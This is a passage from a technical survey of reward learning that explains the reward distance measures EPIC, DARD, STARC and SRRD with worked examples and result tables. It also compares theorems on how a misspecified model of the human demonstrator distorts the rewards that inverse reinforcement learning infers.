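An agent can also score well when its learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and seems fine, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state. They also built two rewards for a small grid with a penalty of 4 for falling off a "cliff". Both rewards lead to the same route when the agent moves reliably, but if it sometimes slips, only one of them makes a detour worthwhile.

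The rollout method can also take a long time because it requires reinforcement learning, and running an untested policy can be dangerous in driving or healthcare. Training a new agent is still an informative test of a reward, but the result doesn't depend on the reward alone.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that requires no training. It converts both rewards to a standard form in which shaping has no effect, then measures how well the two standard forms correlate.

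The standard, or canonical, form of a reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula takes each step's reward, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the new state s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving the old state s. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the step's reward, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′) and the average for leaving s by Φ(s), so both potentials cancel. The last term removes the remainder, which is the same for every step.

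In the cup task, let S and S′ be any of the four places with equal probability, and let every move that the robot can't make have a reward of 0 before shaping. The original and shaped rewards then have the same canonical form:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to laptop | −4 | 3 | −1.34 |
| Laptop to table | 10 | 0 | 6.66 |
| Start to detour | −1 | −3 | 1.66 |
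| Detour to table | 10 | 10 | 6.66 |

Normalisation and comparison happen together. EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, which ignores scale and constant shifts, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Over the four steps in the table, the distance from R is 0 for both 1000R and the shaped reward, 0.47 for the reward that gives a bonus for crossing the laptop, and 1 for −R.

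The steps over which the correlation is computed are called the coverage distribution, and they matter a great deal. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is best under the learned reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the Euclidean size of the true reward, averaged over the coverage distribution, and K says how much more often a policy may take a step than the coverage distribution contains it. The sink shows how loose this can be. A robot that stays there takes a step all the time that makes up 0.1% of the data, so K is at least 1000. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 160,000 times ‖R‖ times the distance.

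In practice, EPIC did much better than the bound guarantees. Gleave and colleagues tested four reward-learning methods in PointMaze, where a point has to move around a wall to a goal, and also trained policies in a second maze with the wall in a different position. They added a reward called Mirage, designed to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Distances here are in thousandths, so 1000 is the maximum. Returns closer to zero are better.

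| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert's actions | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
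| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good policy, even in the new maze. Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them when the data came from random actions or from an expert, but it produced one of the worst policies. Random movement seldom reaches the far side of the wall, and an expert has no reason to visit the false goal. Only a mixture of the two exposed the error, because it sometimes gets round the wall and then wanders. Mirage is an experimental example of the same problem as the sink, a reward that is almost exactly right on the data but disastrous for the policy. EPIC ignores differences in scale and shaping, but it can't detect errors in parts of the environment that the data don't cover.

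### Scoring only what could happen

EPIC has a further problem when the reward is a neural network. Its canonical form averages the reward over pairs of states chosen independently, and for most pairs, moving from one state to the other in a single step is physically impossible. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No such step occurs in the training data, so the network's output for it is arbitrary.

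In the cup task, only four of the sixteen pairs of places are possible moves. Suppose a learned reward matches R on all four but gives −40 to an impossible move from the table back to the laptop. The robot still behaves perfectly, but the EPIC distance becomes 0.87, because the −40 enters the average for leaving the table, and that average enters the canonical form of every step that ends there.

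Wulfe and colleagues' solution, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws the random states from a transition model, an approximate model of the dynamics that predicts where each action leads:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

Here S′ is a state that the model predicts after a random action in s, and S″ is one that it predicts after a random action in s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the last step is again to compute the Pearson distance. The averages now cover only moves that could happen next, except in the final term, which pairs a state reachable from s with a state reachable from s′. That move may be impossible, though it is usually close to a possible one. In the cup task, if the cup stays on the table after delivery, the move with the reward of −40 never occurs and the distance is 0.

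In their experiments, Wulfe and colleagues trained one network by regression on rewards and another on comparisons. They also wrote a reward by hand that was correct, apart from shaping, on possible moves and random noise on impossible ones. As a control, they trained a further regression network on shuffled steps like those that EPIC uses. These are the results for Reacher with data from random actions, with distances again in thousandths:

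| Reward | EPIC | DARD | DARD, learned dynamics | True return of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 529 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled steps | 27.3 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 182 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 165 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the reward learned from comparisons as closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, even though the first reward's policy earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly. In a control, training the network on the kind of steps that EPIC evaluates reduced its EPIC distance from 182 to 27.3, which shows that EPIC's error came from testing the network on steps unlike those it had trained on.

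The evidence that EPIC reverses the order is weaker than the evidence that DARD gets it right. Each figure is an average of five runs, and EPIC's gap of 17 is about one and a half times its standard error, while DARD's gap of 14 is nearly five times its own. EPIC may therefore not distinguish the two rewards at all. The size of a DARD distance is also a poor guide to how much the policy loses. The policy lost nothing when the distance rose from 0 to 49.7, but lost about 50 points when it rose from 49.7 to 63.5.

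In the second task, an agent steered between bouncing balls. EPIC gave distances of 690 and 697 to the regressed and comparison-trained rewards, even though policies trained on those rewards did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. DARD gave 28.4 and 110. But the researchers had deliberately chosen input features that would go wrong on impossible moves, so this task shows only that the problem can be severe.

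### When the transition model is wrong too

For the main results, Wulfe and colleagues used a simulator or simple physics to predict the next state. They repeated the tests with neural networks that had learned the dynamics from random actions, and the distances barely changed in most cases. Errors had little chance to build up because DARD predicts only a step or two ahead, and the fairly simple environments also helped.

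The exception was Reacher with data from an expert. The distance fell from 184 to 143 for the regressed reward and from 251 to 210 for the comparison-trained reward. An expert's arm is usually very near the target, where a tiny movement can determine whether it earns the bonus for touching. The learned dynamics overestimated how far from the target the arm would be next, so many predicted states were clearly outside the bonus zone. Rewards are easy to get right there, which made the learned rewards look more accurate than they were.

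An inaccurate transition model can't make two equivalent rewards look different, because shaping cancels out regardless of what the model predicts. When the rewards aren't equivalent, DARD may report a difference that will never matter if the model predicts impossible moves, or miss one that matters if the model leaves out moves that do occur. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model learned from data with hardly any collisions. Two rewards that disagree only about collisions could then come out the same, unless the evaluation data contained some collisions, since the formula also includes the reward for each recorded step.

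DARD also did badly on a maze task that suited EPIC. For a regressed reward in PointMaze with random actions, DARD gave a distance of 195 and EPIC gave 14.8. DARD subtracts the rewards of neighbouring steps, and in this maze one step changes the reward so little that the subtraction leaves mostly noise. When the researchers made each time step five times longer, the distances fell to 16.3 for DARD and 6.34 for EPIC. DARD uses only moves that are possible under the current dynamics, so it suits settings where the dynamics will stay about the same after deployment. EPIC includes impossible moves to allow for any change in the dynamics.

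### A distance with guarantees in both directions

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S′-redistribution, the change that spreads a reward differently over the possible next states while keeping its average. Skalse and colleagues defined a family of distances that remove both, called Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC. One canonical form that works is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

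where S′ follows the real dynamics and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Averaging over S′ removes the redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s), so it cancels. The next step divides the result by its size, measured with any suitable norm, and the last step takes the distance between the two standardised rewards.

In the cup task, choosing at random gives V = 6.5 at the start and 10 at both middle places. The canonical reward is −1.5 for moving over the laptop, 1.5 for taking the detour, and 0 for the final steps. If crossing the laptop earns a bonus of 4 instead, the first two values become 2.5 and −2.5. Dividing each canonical reward by its size makes the two opposites, so half the Euclidean distance between them is 1, the maximum. EPIC gave 0.47 because both functions give a reward for reaching the table, even though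 the cup gets there either way and the robot chooses only the route.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for every STARC distance d. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π. If the learned reward scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

for some constant U that depends on the environment. There is also a constant L such that, for some pair of policies like this, the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, so a large distance means that optimising the learned reward could be harmful, and an actual training run may still turn out well.

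EPIC has neither bound in this form. Its guarantee depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even in an environment where the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward. A counterexample for DARD has three states in a ring, and every action moves the agent to the next state. Two reward functions that are zero on every possible move but differ on impossible ones rank all policies identically, yet their DARD distance is above zero.

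Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If actions don't affect what happens next, for example, all policies may earn the same reward, and regret is then zero however much the reward functions differ. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance in one environment at a time, but it can then miss errors that would matter in another environment. The perverse reward described earlier gives 50 for spilling the coffee and subtracts 10 for a dry crossing. At a spill probability of 0.1, its STARC distance from the sensible reward is zero. To find the problem, someone would have to recompute the distance with a fuller cup, which is more likely to spill.

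To see how well each distance tracks regret, the researchers compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norms, or 0.873 with a better choice of norm. The norm can matter more than the canonical form. With one bad choice of norm, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

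In larger environments, researchers have to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward and 1.71 for its negative, when the exact values are 0 and 2. The estimates ranked the tested rewards correctly, but nobody could conclude from a figure like 0.90 that a reward is safe. STARC has become useful in theoretical work, where exact values are available. For example, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses it to measure how far a learned reward can be from the true one when the algorithm's behavioural model is wrong.

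### Measuring with patchy data

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that STARC partly defeats its purpose of avoiding the computation needed to train a policy. Estimating V in a large environment requires an iterative method that can take about as much computation as training a policy.

Their main concern is missing data. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one cell to another, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages assume data on nearly all 10,000. In an example with eight states, they applied random shaping 1,000 times and recorded how much the canonical value of one step varied. The standard deviation should be 0, and with complete data it was. It rose to 2.84 with a third of the moves missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

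The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the canonical form. They are chosen so that the shaping still cancels and most of the terms use the kinds of moves found in the data. In grids where agents could only move to adjacent cells, SRRD identified shaped copies of a reward much more reliably than DARD, and EPIC was hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonical form.

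The researchers also used each distance to identify which agent a learned or hand-written reward came from, across seven domains that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. Its advantage was clearest for hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped, and smaller for rewards from IRL. These tests didn't measure how well the distances predict the harm a reward would do, which is harder than recognising an agent.

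### When nobody knows the true reward

Using any of these distances to measure the error in a learned reward requires the true reward, which may not be available outside a benchmark. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them mainly for datasets that already contain true rewards.

Gleave and colleagues suggest carefully building a stand-in for the true reward from a large amount of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one. They also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that a result is more likely to be right if many methods agree on it. That is doubtful when the methods share an assumption about people, because they may all make the same mistake. Wulfe and colleagues propose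 a more modest use, in which a company that regularly retrains a reward model measures how far each version has moved from the last one that worked and has people inspect the differences if the distance is large.

Some researchers also use the distance in training. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) and *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) both include EPIC in the quantity their algorithms optimise. Mirage suggests this is risky, because a reward can be very close to its target on the training data and still have a false goal elsewhere.

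A benchmark's own reward may not match what people want, so a learned reward can be close to it and still be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, a policy trains on that reward, and the model revises the code. In simulated walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the two researchers who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

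## How much does a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator distort the reward?

Every behavioural model is wrong about people to some degree, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. If it does, a better understanding of human psychology will steadily improve learned rewards; otherwise, even a very good model could produce a terrible reward.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) expect the learned reward to improve as the model of the person improves. Skalse and Abate, however, find that the standard models can't guarantee a good reward even when the error in the model is tiny. Both groups have proofs, and their theorems are compatible.

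### A demonstrator designed to mislead

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of parameters θ, such as feature weights. The algorithm chooses the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under its assumed model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the learned parameters and the true ones. The error in the behavioural model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in each state:

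KL = Σ π\*(a | s) log( π\*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ), with the sum over all actions a

Here π\* is the demonstrator's real policy and π̃ is the policy the algorithm assumes. The divergence is zero if the two policies match, and large if the demonstrator often takes actions that have very low probability under π̃.

Their first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. It shows that there is always a demonstrator who is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but whose demonstrations lead to a squared error in the learned reward of more than half the largest possible. The demonstrations needn't be a fluke, since each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take.

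The proof adds a narrow spike of probability around each action in the data. If the spikes are narrow enough, they hardly change the policy as a whole, so the KL divergence stays small. But all the actions the algorithm is given lie under the spikes.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They prefer low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The person picks 1, so the algorithm infers that θ is about 1. But when θ is almost 0, this person finds a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more attractive than the model predicts. The true θ is about 0, so the algorithm's answer is as wrong as it can be.

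Hong and colleagues doubt that real people behave like this. Such a person would have to favour exactly the recorded actions and have little interest in almost identical ones.

### A bound on the error

To exclude such spikes, Hong and colleagues assume that policies are strongly log-concave in θ. With a single parameter, this means that the log probability of every action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some c > 0. They then prove that

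E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2 / c) × E[ KL ]

where θ̃ is the learned parameter and θ\* the true one. The average on the right covers the states that the demonstrator visits, and it uses only the true reward, so the model can be badly wrong about people with other preferences.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. The learned θ̃ maximizes the average log probability of the demonstrator's actions under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, this average is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² lower at θ\* than at θ̃. No model can have a higher average than the demonstrator's own policy, and the assumed model's average at θ\* is lower than that policy's by exactly the KL divergence. The drop from θ̃ to θ\* therefore can't exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound. This proof needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, although Hong and colleagues also require it of the real policy.

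In the cup task, suppose the only unknown is θ, the reward for crossing the laptop, and that its true value is −4. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the user crosses the laptop 4.7% of the time. The real user finds the detour slightly awkward and crosses 10% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.0235. The algorithm infers a θ of −3.2, a squared error of 0.64. If the designers know that θ is between −4 and 2, then c is 0.045 and the bound on the squared error is 1.04. The robot still takes the detour, because it would cross the laptop only if the inferred θ were above −1.

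The bound is much less useful if θ could be anywhere from −10 to 10. In that case c falls to 0.000017 and the bound rises to about 2,800, although no squared error in that range can exceed 400. The constant c depends on how much behaviour changes when the reward changes, so the guarantee weakens as demonstrators become more reliable. For example, users with θ = 9 and θ = 10 would both cross the laptop almost every time, so their behaviour hardly distinguishes them.

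Log-concavity also rules out some ordinary situations. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example that fits this condition, in which someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they found a grid of nine cells that violates it, where moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where its conditions fail could learn a disastrous reward without noticing.

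### False beliefs and impatience

Hong and colleagues also work out how large the KL divergence can be for two common biases. The demonstrator either has the wrong idea of the task or discounts the future differently than the algorithm assumes, but otherwise follows the maximum-entropy model.

One bias is a false belief about the dynamics. For example, people often overestimate how much control they have over random events. If Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next state, over all states and actions, then

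E[ KL ] ≤ 2 |A| Rmax Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest possible reward. The other bias is myopia, or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ\* and the algorithm assumes γ̃, then

E[ KL ] ≤ 2 |A| Rmax |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

Multiplying either bound by 2/c gives a bound on the squared error in the reward. Both bounds go to zero as the bias disappears, but they can be very loose for any particular bias. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second bound on the KL divergence is 500. The divergence in the cup example, where the user crossed the laptop twice as often as predicted, was 0.0235.

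### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

The errors were much smaller in experiments than these constants would imply. Hong and colleagues first tested this on three small grids with lava, a goal worth 3, and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The algorithm had to infer the value of the goal.

Demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping headed for the goal even when the waypoint was closer and safer, while impatient ones settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence. The same false belief about slipping distorted the reward most in the grid where it changed the demonstrator's behaviour most. The divergence in behaviour was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief.

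The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the pilot flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate all ten. People tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers used the imitation policy as the demonstrator, and for the assumed model they mixed that policy with a near-optimal pilot in varying proportions. As the imitation policy's share grew, both the KL divergence and the error in the inferred position of the pad fell. Results were similar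 when they kept the assumed model near-optimal and varied the demonstrator.

These tests are fairly easy. Every task had only one unknown number, and the algorithm was given the correct form of the reward. Mixing in the human policy also moves the model straight towards how the human actually behaves, whereas a psychologist improving a model of people might fix one bias and leave another that it had been cancelling out.

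### What Skalse and Abate count as robust

Skalse and Abate don't limit the reward to a few parameters. The learning algorithm assumes that the demonstrator maps rewards to policies with a function f, but the demonstrator really uses another function, g. If the true reward is R\*, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns some reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate measure the error with a STARC distance d, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

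They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The first condition matters most because it guarantees that the learned reward is within ε of the true one. The second excludes models that would leave the reward too uncertain even if they were correct. The third ensures that the algorithm never encounters behaviour that is impossible under its model, and the fourth ensures that the model is in fact misspecified.

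The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models have an exact test for which errors are tolerable. Such a model f is ε-robust to g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that never changes the reward by more than ε. A bias is therefore tolerable under these models only if it has the same effect as a slight change in what the person wants.

A wrong value of β passes this test. Suppose the algorithm assumes β = 1 but the user's real β is 0.5, so the user takes the detour 82% of the time. The algorithm infers that the detour is better by 1.5 when it is really better by 3. The learned reward is half the true reward, so it ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a wrong β never changes the ranking for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and neither does a wrong weight α in the maximum-entropy model. But this requires β to be the same in every state. If the user is careful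 near the laptop and careless elsewhere, the error is no longer just a change of scale.

The Boltzmann model does even better if the learned reward only has to produce the right optimal policy. It then works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whether the user takes the detour 51% or 99% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover the user in the first section who crossed the laptop nine times in ten because the detour was awkward to demonstrate.

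Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, rank the three standard models of the demonstrator by how robust they are to misspecification. The Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate misspecification, the optimality model is highly sensitive to it, and the maximum causal entropy model is somewhere between.

### Small changes in behaviour

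Suppose a demonstrator's policy is always within some small distance δ of what the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantees a reward error of at most ε only if the model predicts policies more than δ apart for any two rewards more than ε apart. They also prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any δ above 0 and any ε below 1, the largest possible distance between rewards. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous, so neither meets it.

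In the cup task, if every reward is a thousand times smaller, a user with β = 1 takes the detour 50.075% of the time. If the signs are also reversed, the user takes it 49.925% of the time. The behaviour differs by only 0.15 percentage points, so a tiny bias or a little sampling error could lead the learner to infer the opposite of the true reward.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer paper that the problem this proof identifies arises only for rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. Their shorter paper shows that setting a minimum size for the reward isn't enough to solve it if the algorithm still considers every reward of some fixed size, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. Adding either a tiny reward or its negative to the same large shaping term gives two large rewards that are almost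 identical but rank policies in opposite orders. The size limit would have to apply to what remains after removing shaping and S′-redistribution. It would also need a maximum, because demonstrators with very large rewards hardly ever make the mistakes that reveal how much they care.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that an almost correct discount factor would give an almost correct ranking of policies. A year later, they proved that this isn't guaranteed. If potential shaping doesn't affect a behavioural model's predictions, the model is not ε-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any ε below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 is about what one would expect between two unrelated rewards. The theorem covers all three standard models and every environment in which actions make a difference.

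The problem appears even in an environment with a single choice. From a start state, an agent enters either A or B and stays there forever. The reward is 1 per step in A, including the step on which the agent enters, and 0 in B. Shaping for γ = 0.95, with a potential of 100 for B and 0 elsewhere, changes the reward for entering B to 0.95 × 100 = 95 and the reward for each further step there to 0.95 × 100 − 100 = −5.

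| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each step in A, including entry | 1 | 1 |
| Entering B | 0 | 95 |
| Each further step in B | 0 | −5 |
| Return from A at γ = 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Return from B at γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Return from A at γ = 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Return from B at γ = 0.90 | 0 | 50 |

The shaped version of B gives a reward of 95, followed by a penalty of 5 at every later step. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalties cancel the reward, so they choose A, as they would if B offered nothing. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 gives less weight to the later penalties and chooses B.

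The size of the effect is easy to derive. If the shaping uses γ₁ but the agent discounts by γ₂, the shaping changes the return of a path by

Σ γ₂ᵗ ( γ₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each state after the first appears twice, once as the destination of a step with weight γ₁γ₂ᵗ⁻¹ and once as the origin of the next step with weight −γ₂ᵗ. Collecting these terms gives

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ⁻¹ Φ(sₜ), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

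The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the discount factors match, and otherwise depends on which states the agent visits. For B, it is 0.05 × 100 / (1 − 0.90) = 50, as in the table.

This also explains the figure of 0.5 in the theorem. At γ = 0.90, the two rewards in the table rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.95 behaves identically under both. An algorithm that wrongly assumes 0.90 therefore learns the same reward in either case, and no single reward can be closer than 0.5 to both.

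Making the discount factors more similar doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough potential still causes it. The shaped reward favours B whenever Φ(B) exceeds 1 / (γ₁ − γ₂). That threshold is 20 for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, and 1,000 for 0.95 and 0.949. In the second case, the loan would have to be more than 950, with repayments of more than 50 per step.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

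A similar theorem covers the dynamics, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. If a behavioural model depends only on the average reward of each action, then for any ε below 0.5 it is not ε-robust to any error in the dynamics, even a tiny one that affects just one action in one state.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap round. The grid is slippery, so choosing "right" moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left. A demonstrator who knows the grid is slippery behaves the same way under both. If the grid weren't slippery, the agent would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

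As with the discount factor, a smaller error requires a more extreme reward. If the agent slipped on only 1% of moves, the reward for the diagonal step would have to be 199 to keep the average at 1.

### Why both sets of results are true

The choice between A and B can reproduce both groups' results. Suppose the demonstrator has the true reward, a discount factor of 0.95 and β = 0.1, and so enters A 88% of the time. The algorithm is given the correct β but the wrong discount factor, 0.90.

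If the only unknown is the reward A gives per step, an algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 learns a reward of 2 instead of 1, because 2 / (1 − 0.90) gives the same return of 20. If it assumes 0.949, it learns 1.02. The agent goes to A in both cases, and the error in the reward shrinks smoothly as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, as Hong and colleagues predict.

If the algorithm can give any reward to any step, it might still learn that A gives a reward of 2 per step, or it might learn that entering A gives 92 and each further step gives −8. At γ = 0.90, the second reward function also gives A a return of 92 − 0.9 × 8 / 0.1 = 20, so it fits the data equally well. At the demonstrator's real discount factor of 0.95, the return is 92 − 0.95 × 8 / 0.05 = −60, and an agent that plans with this reward function goes to B. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow this kind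 of error.

The most important difference between the two theories is therefore whether they assume that the data identify a unique reward. Hong and colleagues do, though they call the assumption "rather strong" and treat it as a separate issue. Their condition of strong log-concavity also implies uniqueness. If adding any amount of shaping to the reward leaves the probability of every action unchanged, the log probability is flat in that direction. The constant c is then zero, and the bound of 2/c times the KL divergence becomes infinite. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the uniqueness assumption and that Hong and colleagues never establish when log-concavity should hold.

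The two groups also measure errors in the reward differently. When the algorithm learns a reward of 2 for A instead of 1, the squared error is 1 but the STARC distance is 0, because the ranking of policies is right. When it reverses the cup rewards that are a thousand times smaller, the squared error is tiny but the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. The robot then loses only 0.003 of the true reward, but STARC measures this relative to the largest possible loss, which is also 0.003. So the theorem about small changes in behaviour is less alarming if one cares about the absolute loss. The same isn't true of the theorem about discount factors, since an agent that enters B in the last example loses 20.

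Finally, Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over datasets and visited states, whereas Skalse and Abate require every possible reward to be inferred correctly, so a single counterexample violates their definition. Their theorem on the discount factor uses an ordinary demonstrator, unlike the one with the spikes, and an unusual reward.

Skalse and Abate accept that a probabilistic version would sometimes be more relevant. If the true reward almost certainly belongs to some limited set, and the algorithm chooses from the same set, then it only has to be robust within that set. For example, if only one step in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so a wrong value does no harm. Similarly, an algorithm that prefers small rewards would choose 2 per step over 92 followed by −8. But these restrictions help only if they are true of the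 person. An algorithm that rules out large payments followed by small costs will misunderstand someone who really is deciding whether to take a loan.

### Which assumptions fit people

A wrong discount factor is harder to dismiss than the demonstrator with the spikes. Skalse and Abate cite research in which estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and note that it can be hard to tell which discount factor produced a given policy. There is also extensive evidence that people don't discount by a constant factor. So an algorithm that assumes one is almost always wrong to some extent, and the error is most dangerous when people are weighing present benefits against future drawbacks.

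The tolerance for a wrong β holds only for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, so it offers less reassurance about real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact value of every action and then choose among them at random. Someone who makes mistakes because they can't work out those values doesn't fit the model at any β.

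Designers can make the reward unique by learning only a few feature weights, as in the Lunar Lander experiments. But then the true reward may not be among the options, for example if the user cares about a feature that isn't on the list.

Another way to make the learned reward unique is to impose a normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fixes in advance the average reward in each state under a reference policy, which removes the freedom to add shaping. The error in the learned reward then has two parts, one from estimating Q and one from estimating the demonstrator's policy. The second part grows with 1 / (1 − γ) and with how poorly the data cover the relevant states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a normalisation and proves that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error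 in the estimated log probabilities of actions.

These results support the optimists on small errors in the observed behaviour. They measure the absolute error in the reward and hold the dynamics and discount factor fixed, so they don't contradict Skalse and Abate. Normalisation is also only a convention unless the person's true reward satisfies it. If it doesn't, the learned reward can differ from the true one by a shaping term, which is harmless only if the discount factor is right.

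Skalse and Abate also cite some direct evidence on realistic biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a range of biases from behavioural psychology and found that wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrank when the models became more accurate. This agrees with what Hong and colleagues found for the ten pilots. Skalse and Abate's own analysis assumes unlimited data, and they leave experiments to future work, so their theorems don't show how often an ordinary algorithm would pick one of the harmful rewards.

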